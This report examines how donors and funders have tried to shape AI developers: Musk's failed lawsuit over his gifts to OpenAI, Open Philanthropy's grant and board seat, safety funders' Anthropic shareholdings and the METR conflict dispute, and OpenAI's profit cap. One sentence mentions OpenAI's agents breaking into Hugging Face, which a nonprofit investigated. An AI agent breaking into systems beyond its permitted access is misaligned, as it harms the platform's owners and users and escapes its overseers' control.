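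Donors have standing to enforce a gift mainly where a contract or statute grants it. The Uniform Trust Code, which most states have adopted in some form, lets a person who creates a charitable trust sue to enforce it. But a donation to a charity for its general work doesn't necessarily create a trust, and California hasn't adopted the code.

California law is in dispute over when a donor can sue to enforce a gift. In its October 2025 request for judgment without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that a donor needs a reversionary interest to sue, meaning a right to get the property back, and that Musk had expressly disclaimed one. It cited a law review article that found nearly all modern American authorities deny standing to donors who kept no such right.

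Gonzalez Rogers disagreed. She relied on the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of trust law under which the person who created a charitable trust can enforce it. The previous edition had excluded that person unless they had a special interest. She also noted that in the Los Angeles case the money would have gone to another medical school, not back to the donor, so that donor had no reversionary interest either.

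Her ruling helps future donors, but other courts do not have to follow it. Musk also still had to prove that his gifts had created a trust. Under the Restatement, a gift to a charity for a specific purpose can create a trust, but a gift for the charity's general purposes does not.

### What Musk gave and what he was told

Musk co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and co-chaired it with Sam Altman. His $38 million was more than a quarter of the roughly $133 million in donations OpenAI reported for 2016 to 2020. He gave $5 million a quarter until 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent, with the last payment in September 2020. His lawyer has put the total at about $45 million, according to Fortune (2025).

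Musk's cash went first through YC.org, a charity that acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. In a donor-advised fund, the donor takes a tax deduction at once and recommends grants later, but the charity that runs the fund owns the money. OpenAI argued that giving this way had cut Musk's legal connection to the gifts. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that it had not, because he had recommended the donations and the funds had made them. She thought the opposite rule would leave the donors of a large share of charitable gifts unable to enforce them.

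Musk said he gave OpenAI money on the conditions that it stay a nonprofit and stay open source. OpenAI's founding certificate stated that its technology would benefit the public and that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". OpenAI replied that these were its general purposes, which apply to every donation. Its tax returns and audited accounts, which Musk had access to, had reported no restricted gifts. Musk did give specific instructions for some Tesla cars, naming four employees who should have them, and OpenAI complied.

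At a hearing in early 2025, the judge asked why Musk had given tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. Musk's lawyer answered that the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust".

The best written evidence for Musk dates from September 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to raise more capital. His co-founders appeared to favour a for-profit affiliate, and Musk emailed them that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Greg Brockman, another founder, sent a similar assurance through a colleague.

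In his private notes from that November, however, Brockman wrote that if they became a "b-corp", a type of for-profit company, three months after saying they were committed to the nonprofit, "then it was a lie". Gonzalez Rogers said in her January ruling that a jury could read the notes as a sign that he meant to deceive Musk. OpenAI answered that the assurances were expressions of feeling rather than promises, and that Musk received them only after he had stopped his quarterly payments.

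In early 2018 Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board in February. In August Altman sent him draft terms for OpenAI LP, the capped-profit company, and in March 2019 a draft of its public announcement. Musk didn't reply to either message, but after press coverage he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the company. OpenAI then moved substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and all its employees, into OpenAI LP. There is no evidence that Altman told Musk about this transfer or the size of the cap on profits.

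### The claims and the remedies

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and dropped that case in June. He filed again in federal court in August, and the complaint grew to 26 claims. The judge dismissed many of them, and Musk gave up his contract claim in October 2025.

The two claims that mattered in the end were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. For the first, Musk had to show that he gave the money for a specific charitable purpose and that OpenAI had abandoned that purpose by becoming, in effect, a closed, profit-making business. Unjust enrichment doesn't require a signed contract. Musk argued that OpenAI had accepted his money on an implied understanding and kept the benefit after breaking it. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust. His evidence included a 2018 email in which Microsoft's technology chief wondered whether OpenAI's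 big donors knew of its commercial plans.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers gave mixed assessments of the strength of Musk's case but did not decide it. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in advance. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her calling the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up". She also indicated that if there was a trust, the balance of fairness would favour Musk. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract a donor can't control whether a nonprofit becomes a for-profit company. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers found enough disagreement about the terms of the gifts, and about when Musk learned of the changes, to send the case to trial.

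Musk changed what he wanted shortly before the trial. In an April filing, OpenAI (2026) complained that in January he had asked for one remedy, a payment of more than $100 billion from the nonprofit to himself. His expert had multiplied the current value of OpenAI's company by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that the expert attributed to Musk. This would have given Musk more than 2,600 times what he gave, as a share of the gains his money had helped to produce.

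On 7 April Musk asked instead for the gains to go to the OpenAI nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and unwind the October 2025 recapitalization, which had replaced capped interests with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation. OpenAI objected that the judge had already ruled that Musk couldn't sue on the nonprofit's behalf. It added that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had approved the recapitalization with conditions. It also argued that in California only the attorney general, a director or enough of the members may ask a court to remove a charity's director.

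OpenAI had an interest in making the change look cynical, but any donor would face the same difficulty. A donor who asks for the money personally would be taking it from the charity they say they want to protect, while one who asks for it to go to the charity is making the charity's own claim and may lack standing.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. The nine jurors were advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could consider their view but had to decide the claims herself. The jurors deliberated for about 90 minutes and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. She adopted the finding and dismissed the claims the same day. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, report that she said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

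The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits for suing as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. California law can delay the start of these periods until the plaintiff discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. Musk sued in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 for the trust claim and August 2022 for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists a third cut-off of November 2021, which fits the claim against Microsoft, since Musk added the company to the case in November 2024.

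The central question at trial was therefore what Musk knew and when. OpenAI relied on the drafts that Altman had sent him and on Microsoft's public $1 billion investment in July 2019. In September 2020, almost a year before the earliest cut-off date, Musk responded publicly to reports that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3. He wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

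Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him little. The March 2019 message, for example, assured him that investors knew they should never expect a profit. He said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft announced a further $10 billion investment. The jury rejected this argument, but a verdict form doesn't give reasons, so nobody can tell which event the jurors thought should have alerted him.

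The jurors answered two of the eight questions on the verdict form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that they stopped at the question of timing, so MLex's summary is misleading when it describes the result as a verdict that OpenAI's side did not breach the trust. No court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, or whether OpenAI breached one.

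Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the lawsuit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, since Musk had started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI maintained that a nonprofit still controlled it and that its mission had not changed. It also argued that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit OpenAI, as long as he controlled it. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company, which had produced a great deal of value for the nonprofit.

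Each side has evidence for part of its account. Brockman's notes support Musk's complaint about candour, but Musk's plan to attach OpenAI to Tesla makes it harder to believe that he objected to commercial control as such.

### The appeal

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Bloomberg Law said the case was heading there with its core claims untested. That summer, International Business Times repeated Musk's promise but did not report a filing in this case. The Ninth Circuit appeal it did report was in a separate lawsuit, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. There has been no reported decision on an appeal about the gifts.

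An appeal would be difficult. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that when the deadline to sue passed is a question of fact, according to Fortune (2026), and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Musk would have a better chance by showing that she applied the wrong legal test or gave the jury wrong instructions. Even if he succeeded, the likely result would be another trial rather than a ruling that OpenAI had betrayed its donors.

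### What a donor should write, and when to sue

A donor in Musk's position in 2016 should have had OpenAI sign an agreement before the first payment. His two conditions would have needed precise wording, because "remain a nonprofit" leaves open whether the nonprofit may own a company, and "open source" doesn't settle whether OpenAI could withhold a model it considered dangerous. The agreement could have required the donor's consent before OpenAI moved most of its staff or intellectual property to another entity, or gave anyone an exclusive licence. It would also have had to bind any successor that received those assets.

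The agreement should give the donor an express right to sue, and should name another charity to receive the money after a breach. If the money comes through a donor-advised fund, the donor doesn't own it and may be unable to impose conditions on it. The fund would have to agree to the terms, or the donor could give directly instead.

Putting a promise in writing also affects the deadline for suing, because California generally allows four years for a claim on a written contract. If OpenAI had promised in writing not to license its models exclusively, and a court treated the GPT-3 licence of September 2020 as the breach, Musk would have had until September 2024 to sue, so his federal lawsuit of August 2024 would have been just in time.

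Without such a contract, Musk should have acted much earlier. The safest assumption was that the limitation periods began when OpenAI announced OpenAI LP in March 2019, which gave him until March 2021 to claim unjust enrichment and until March 2022 to claim breach of trust. He would have missed both deadlines even if the periods had begun about 18 months later, with his public criticism in September 2020. California's attorney general has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so a donor who has run out of time can still ask that office to act. Musk had asked it for permission to sue in the state's name, and it refused.

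Suing early is risky. If Musk had sued in 2019, when the nonprofit still controlled the company, a court might have ruled that OpenAI had not yet breached any commitment. A donor in that position can propose a tolling agreement, in which both sides pause the deadline for suing while they talk. If the recipient refuses, the donor at least knows that the deadline still applies. The grant agreement can also require the recipient to certify each year that it has made none of the forbidden transfers, and to report any plan for such a transfer before signing. The donor then has a dated record and doesn't have to judge from press releases whether a gradual change has gone too far.

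## Board seats and shareholdings for safety funders

A funder with a board seat can hear about a plan and vote against it before the organization carries it out, while a donor who relies on a contract has to find out about a breach and then go to court. Open Philanthropy wanted this kind of influence when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Other people worried about AI risk have bought shares in developers, which may bring votes but also give the owner a reason to want the developer to grow.

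### What one seat gives

A director receives information, takes part in discussions and has one vote. American law generally lets directors inspect an organization's records for any purpose connected with their job. But management prepares the papers for most meetings, and a director can't ask about a plan they have never heard of. Helen Toner, who joined OpenAI's board in 2021, later accused Altman of repeated dishonesty, as Hetzner (2024) reported. She said the board learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT.

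Boards normally decide by majority vote. On a board of six, a director needs three allies to pass a motion and two to block one. A funder that wants a veto needs a separate rule, in the bylaws or a contract, that certain decisions require its consent or that of its director.

When a funder's director leaves the board, the funder doesn't automatically get to choose the next one. An investor in a company can sign a voting agreement in which the other shareholders promise to elect whomever the investor names. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, and directors of such charities usually elect their own successors. A funder that wants to keep filling a seat there needs bylaws that give it that right and prevent the board from removing the right without the funder's agreement.

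Some funders settle for a board observer, who attends meetings and reads the papers but doesn't vote. Microsoft took an observer seat at OpenAI in late 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. The organization can usually ask an observer to leave the room for sensitive discussions, so the observer may miss those that matter most to a safety funder.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. The grant was general support, so OpenAI could spend all of it on capabilities work. Open Philanthropy (2017) acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art in AI. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, published a notice with the same terms.

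OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, which could have led to a restricted grant. Open Philanthropy proposed the partnership instead. It thought general support would probably do some good by itself, but said the case for the grant depended on the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with one of the few industrial laboratories trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates. It expected such laboratories to give safety researchers a place to work and make their concerns respectable. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought a close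 relationship would help it respond to events it couldn't predict, which a grant for one line of research would not.

Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He expected to press for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

Open Philanthropy's main reservation was about OpenAI's emphasis, at its launch, on distributing AI widely. The funder thought this might reduce the risks, but might also increase them because some breakthroughs could be too dangerous to share. OpenAI's later statements had come closer to Open Philanthropy's view. The funder knew of no clear remaining disagreement but expected that some might appear.

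Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had relied largely on its technical advisers when it picked out OpenAI and DeepMind, so at least two of the people advising it worked for the organization that received the money. It also consulted other laboratories and safety groups. Publishing the relationships let readers discount its judgement of OpenAI, but they had no independent assessment to use instead.

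Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years. One question was whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published an answer.

### Karnofsky's departure and the question of a successor

Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages. Karnofsky was one of six directors at the end of 2017 and one of nine by the summer of 2021. He resigned that autumn, citing a potential conflict because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. He seems to have stayed on OpenAI's board for some months after Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May.

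Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in September 2021. Loeber inferred from this that Karnofsky had chosen her for his seat. But the grant announcement mentions no right to name a successor, and a reader replied to Loeber that the arrangement had covered only three years and expired. The contract isn't public. Karnofsky may well have recommended Toner, but there is no good evidence that Open Philanthropy had a legal right to the seat after he left. When she resigned after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023, Open Philanthropy had no evident way to replace her.

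A permanent right would have caused a different problem, because it would have let Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, choose a director for Anthropic's closest rival. US antitrust law also restricts the same person from serving on the boards of competing companies, and enforcers have sometimes applied this when one firm had a different representative on each board.

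### How far $30 million went

OpenAI's founders announced in 2015 that donors had pledged $1 billion. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) pointed out that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was only 3% of that amount. He argued that OpenAI must therefore have wanted something other than the money, most likely an endorsement from a leading safety funder. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

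A commenter replied that pledging money is different from giving it. The distinction mattered because OpenAI reported roughly $133 million in donations for 2016 to 2020, and Open Philanthropy gave nearly a quarter of that. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, so a $10 million instalment of Open Philanthropy's grant would have covered nearly a third of the year's costs. Musk also stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million that year, so the grant helped fill the gap.

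OpenAI soon raised much larger sums. In the table below, the October 2025 valuation comes from Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) and the May 2026 valuation from Forbes' *Fortunes Of Anthropic’s Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each*. Those two rows compare the grant with what investors think the whole company is worth, rather than with money it had received.

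| Compared with | Amount | $30 million as a share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pledges announced in 2015 | $1B | 3% |
| Donations reported for 2016–2020 | $133M | 23% |
| Microsoft's investment in 2019 | $1B | 3% |
| Microsoft's investment in 2023 | $10B | 0.3% |
| OpenAI's valuation in October 2025 | $500B | 0.006% |
| OpenAI's valuation in May 2026 | $852B | 0.004% |

A grantmaker can only threaten to withhold money it hasn't yet paid. On the announced schedule, Open Philanthropy would have had little or nothing left to withhold by 2020, and by then OpenAI had funding from Microsoft. Karnofsky still had his vote on OpenAI's board. He was a member when OpenAI created OpenAI LP in March 2019 and when Microsoft got its exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020, but there is no public record of how he voted on either.

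### Whether the seat did any good

Critics say the grant made OpenAI look more responsible than it was and encouraged people who cared about safety to work there, while the board seat achieved little. One calculated that $30 million could have funded an organization the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for four to ten years.

There is little direct evidence about whether people took the grant as an endorsement of OpenAI. Hoffman worried that within a year, people deciding where to put their resources would see it as a sign of approval. One of his readers replied that OpenAI already had money, famous founders and all the talent it wanted. Nobody seems to have asked OpenAI's early employees whether the grant affected their decision to join.

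Moskovitz has defended the grant. He saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without it, and OpenAI was indeed more than a year old when the grant was announced. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company earlier, or its original donors would have given more. He was sceptical that Open Philanthropy had sped up AI development and hoped it had done the opposite.

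Moskovitz's critics answer that extra money lets a laboratory run more experiments before it has to impress investors. The spending figures support this, since a grant covering nearly a third of a year's costs pays for a lot of research. Moskovitz could still be right if other donors would have replaced the money, but the largest known donor was stopping his regular payments, and most of the promised billion never arrived as donations.

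Moskovitz said that Karnofsky made room for safety concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to show what any single director changes, and that he wasn't sure what he could legally share. According to a secondhand account, an Open Philanthropy employee said that the seat led to good changes, but that confidentiality agreements prevented her from describing them. Her claim may be true, but outsiders can't check it.

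The public evidence of what the board did is less encouraging. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a New York Times report that the researchers who later founded Anthropic asked the board to push Altman out, and left OpenAI when this failed. Karnofsky was a director at the time, though the report doesn't describe his response. In 2022, after leaving the board, he wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI used agreements that stop former staff from criticising it. Reporters revealed in 2024 that it did. Few boards read the paperwork for departing employees, but a director overseeing safety would have had good reason to ask about it, because such agreements can silence the people most likely to report a problem.

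Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board probably helped keep safety on the board's agenda, but I know of no public document that connects a particular OpenAI decision to his presence.

### Safety funders as shareholders

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, invested early in DeepMind and advised the company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, its investors gave up their shares and any votes that came with them. A shareholder who wants to keep influence after a sale has to get the buyer to agree to it.

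In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A, its first large funding round, and Moskovitz also took part. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, drawing on CNBC reporting, says Tallinn wanted to support a company that put safety first and didn't expect to make a profit. It puts Anthropic's value in that round at about $461 million, while the Estonian newspaper Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives $623 million. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, at least 2,400 times its Series A valuation.

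The size of Tallinn's stake isn't public, but he told Estonian journalists that several later funding rounds had heavily diluted it. Dilution happens when a company sells new shares. If someone owns 10 of a company's 100 shares and the company sells 25 new ones to other people, that person's stake falls from 10% to 8%. The smaller stake may be worth far more money, but it carries a smaller share of the votes.

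Anthropic's voting rules reduce this influence further. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the ordinary Class A shares together have 49.9% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and the founders' single Class F share has the rest. An investor with 1% of the Class A shares therefore has about half a percent of that vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, served on Anthropic's board in the company's early years and had left by mid-2024. Some observers thought that his board seat was more valuable than his grantmaking, and that Open Philanthropy could easily have found someone with similar views to take over his grantmaking. Neither organization appears to have published any agreement that let Open Philanthropy choose the next director.

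The largest early investment from someone associated with AI safety came from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose companies put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022. Dario Amodei later said he had seen enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy managers sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, most of it to investors with no connection to AI safety, including an Abu Dhabi state fund. The managers had to get the best price for FTX's creditors, so they could not favour buyers who cared about safety. If the shares had carried ordinary voting rights, those votes could have gone to the highest bidder.

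### When an endowment grows with a developer

A funder who owns part of a frontier developer becomes richer when the developer succeeds, including at capabilities work. The funder may hesitate to fund research that could damage the company or to support regulation that would slow it down. Grantees may also hesitate to do such research or support such regulation, even if nobody has asked them to hold back.

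Moskovitz and Tuna tried to deal with the personal part of this conflict by giving their shares away. Forbes reported that they had moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, and Moskovitz says the shares are "entirely in our foundation" with "no personal benefit". They can't spend the gains on themselves, but the foundation still has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, of which $7 billion is in one AI developer's shares. If a damaging safety report halves the share price, the foundation loses $3.5 billion. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, so at that rate the loss would cut its grants by $175 million a year. Even a foundation that wants to reduce AI risk could be reluctant to fund the report.

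A respectable argument for keeping the shares is what economists call mission hedging. If AI companies grow faster than expected, the dangers may arrive sooner, and a safety funder with AI shares will have more money when it needs it most. The argument works best if the funder uses the extra money to oppose the company when necessary, which its trustees would have to be willing to do even if it lowers the value of its endowment.

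The simplest remedy is for the funder to sell its shares. Private shares are difficult to sell in large amounts, but Anthropic's listing makes a sale easier. Tax law will rarely require a sale, because the limits on how much of a business a private foundation may own don't apply to holdings of 2% or less. A funder can also have people with no stake in any developer decide on grants for evaluators, or give an evaluator several years' money in advance so that a fall in the share price can't affect its budget.

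The conflict may soon affect much more of the field. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that Anthropic expects about a fifth of its shares to go to public-benefit purposes, through its co-founders' pledges, matched employee donations and a new fund holding 5% of the company. Anthropic will own the fund through a limited liability company. Unlike a private foundation, the fund won't have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns, though Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities.

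Some groups that depend on this kind of money investigate AI developers. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and Stan argues that the next wave of such funding depends on the AI companies going public. A funder with Anthropic shares might benefit from a report that embarrasses OpenAI, so Redwood's conflict of interest may not favour the company it investigated.

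### The accusations of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and suggested METR as one such evaluator. METR is a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do and how dangerous they might be. Two days later, Bass (2026), who writes on Substack, called for a congressional investigation. He alleged that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" because it depended on organizations whose money came from Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. He also alleged that the same money paid for alarming news coverage of AI, and that this coverage increased demand for evaluators. Protos covered the post in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* and said it had not checked his claims.

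Bass put the foundation's stake at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Both figures imply a share of about 0.8%, given that investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. But Forbes gave 0.8% as an upper limit, and a constant share ignores dilution from the funding rounds in between, so the stake was probably worth less than $7.7 billion in May 2026. Bass also said that the stake made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets but doesn't name Anthropic, so it can't confirm this.

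Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not literally gone to his organization, which is legally separate from Good Ventures. METR says it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR refuses money from the developers it evaluates and from their employees, but accepts free use of the developers' models for testing. It had raised $71 million in six months, and its funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, and organizations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on AI safety. The Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, acknowledges that Coefficient Giving had supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors have no control over its reporting.

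The payroll claim is therefore wrong if taken literally, and Bass gave no evidence that a funder had influenced any of METR's findings. The weaker claim, that some AI safety funding rises and falls with Anthropic's share price, is correct by Moskovitz's own account. How much this affects METR depends on how much of its budget comes from funders with Anthropic shares.

METR's published work doesn't show whether it is independent of Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi notes that METR questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. An independent evaluator could have responded this way, but so could one that wanted to criticise the company without hurting it.

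In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the employees may publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and details of how the models are built. This restricts Anthropic's control over what METR publishes, but the conflict Bass described comes from the donors' investments. To judge how large that conflict is, outsiders would need a breakdown of METR's budget by funder and a list of the AI shares each funder holds.

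## OpenAI's cap on investor returns

OpenAI's first investors had a cap on their returns, unlike Anthropic's early investors. When OpenAI LP began in March 2019, the nonprofit kept the right to everything above each investor's cap. OpenAI was still losing money when it dropped the cap in October 2025, so there is no public record of the cap ever reducing a payment.

### How the capped-profit company worked

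OpenAI LP was a limited partnership that the nonprofit ran as general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners, with a claim on profits but no part in management. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. OpenAI named Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among them. Later investors each negotiated their own cap, and OpenAI expected these caps to be lower as the risk fell. Microsoft was not in the first round, according to Fortune (2019), so the usually quoted 100-times cap did not automatically apply to its $1 billion investment. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. He apparently meant the cap for new investors.

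The investors received what OpenAI called profit-participation units instead of shares. According to a 2023 Economist article republished by FastBull, these gave a claim on future profits but no ownership rights. OpenAI could also reinvest all its profits until its board decided that the company had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of intellectual work. OpenAI told investors to think of the money as closer to a donation. But holders could sell their units, and early employees had several chances to do this, so people could get rich from OpenAI long before it paid out any profit.

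The order of payment mattered because the nonprofit came last. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* reports that the earliest investors and employees got paid first, up to their caps, that Microsoft took most of the near-term profits under a separate profit-sharing arrangement, and that the nonprofit received what was left after those claims. The details are uncertain because Sacra, a company-research site, worked from a few sources, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the full order. OpenAI did publish one safeguard, which allowed only board members without a financial stake to vote on payouts.

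### The cap in numbers

The formula is:

payout = the smaller of *s* × *P* and *m* × *I*

*P* is the total profit the company ever distributes, *s* is the investor's share of it, *I* is the sum invested and *m* is the cap multiple. An investor who put in $10 million under a cap multiple of 100 could receive at most $1 billion. Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* uses the same example. In the table, this investor is entitled to 1% of profits, a figure chosen for illustration.

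| Total profit distributed | 1% of it | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives from this share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $10B | $100M | $100M | $0 |
| $100B | $1B | $1B | $0 |
| $1T | $10B | $1B | $9B |
| $10T | $100B | $1B | $99B |

TechCrunch reported in 2019 that some people thought the new structure might leave OpenAI no different from other AI startups. A cap of 100 times the investment looks generous because very few investments return that much, but it turned out to be within reach. Ignoring dilution, a stake bought when OpenAI was worth less than $5 billion was worth more than 100 times its cost at the company's $500 billion valuation in October 2025.

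In 2023 the press reported that OpenAI had quietly weakened the cap. *Non-profit motives*, another Economist article, says a rule change would raise the 100-fold cap by 20% a year starting in 2025, and The Information, a technology news site, reported the same. OpenAI has never acknowledged the change. The article on FastBull said OpenAI had loosened the cap and tied it to an annual rate of return, but would not confirm the maximum rate. These accounts are consistent, because an investor who reaches a cap that rises 20% a year can keep earning 20% a year. The report is probably right, though no published contract confirms it.

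If the 20% annual increases compounded, a multiple of 100 would reach about 619 after ten increases (100 × 1.2¹⁰). The most that the $10 million investor could receive would rise from $1 billion to about $6.2 billion. If the company distributed $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $3.8 billion from this investor's share instead of $9 billion. If the 20% applied only to the original 100, the multiple would reach 300. The reports don't specify which method applied. OpenAI abolished the cap in the year the increases were due to begin.

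### What a cap can do

A cap changes who receives very large profits. If AI made OpenAI the richest company in history, most of the money would go to a charity with a public mission instead of to a few venture funds. That would matter a lot to anyone worried about inequality, but a safety funder also wants to know how the cap affects the company's behaviour before profits get that large.

The cap has some effect when returns are near it. Suppose the investor with a 1% share can push for either a cautious plan with a certain profit of $100 billion or a reckless one with a 20% chance of $1 trillion and an 80% chance of nothing. Without a cap, the cautious plan pays the investor $1 billion and the reckless one pays $2 billion on average. With the investor's return capped at $1 billion, the reckless plan pays only $200 million on average, so the investor should prefer the cautious one.

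If both plans were ten times smaller, the cautious one would pay $100 million and the reckless one would average $200 million, with or without the cap. An investor whose returns are below the cap has the same reasons as any other investor to want fast growth and more capable products. OpenAI's profits stayed below the cap for as long as it existed.

The nonprofit had the opposite financial incentive. It would be paid only after everyone else, so it had reason to hope for an enormous success. In the larger example, it gets nothing from this investor's share under the cautious plan and $1.8 billion on average under the reckless one. The cap itself gave the nonprofit's directors no reason to be careful, though their legal duty to its mission was supposed to outweigh the financial incentive.

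The cap also did not limit spending on capabilities, because a company pays for chips and researchers before it has any profit to distribute. Once investors have reached their caps, they also lose nothing if the company spends its next billion dollars on a larger model.

Raising more capital also increased the amount investors could receive before the nonprofit got anything. If OpenAI raised another $10 billion with returns capped at five times the investment, it would owe investors up to $50 billion more before the nonprofit received what was left. A company that needed little outside money could more easily keep such a promise, but OpenAI needed a lot.

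### The windfall clause

A proposal from the same year, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), ties the promise to a company's profits instead of its investors' returns. AI firms would commit in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The amount would depend on the firm's profit as a share of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year), with rates that work like income tax brackets.

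| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm donates |
|---|---:|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion) and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). In total it owes $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

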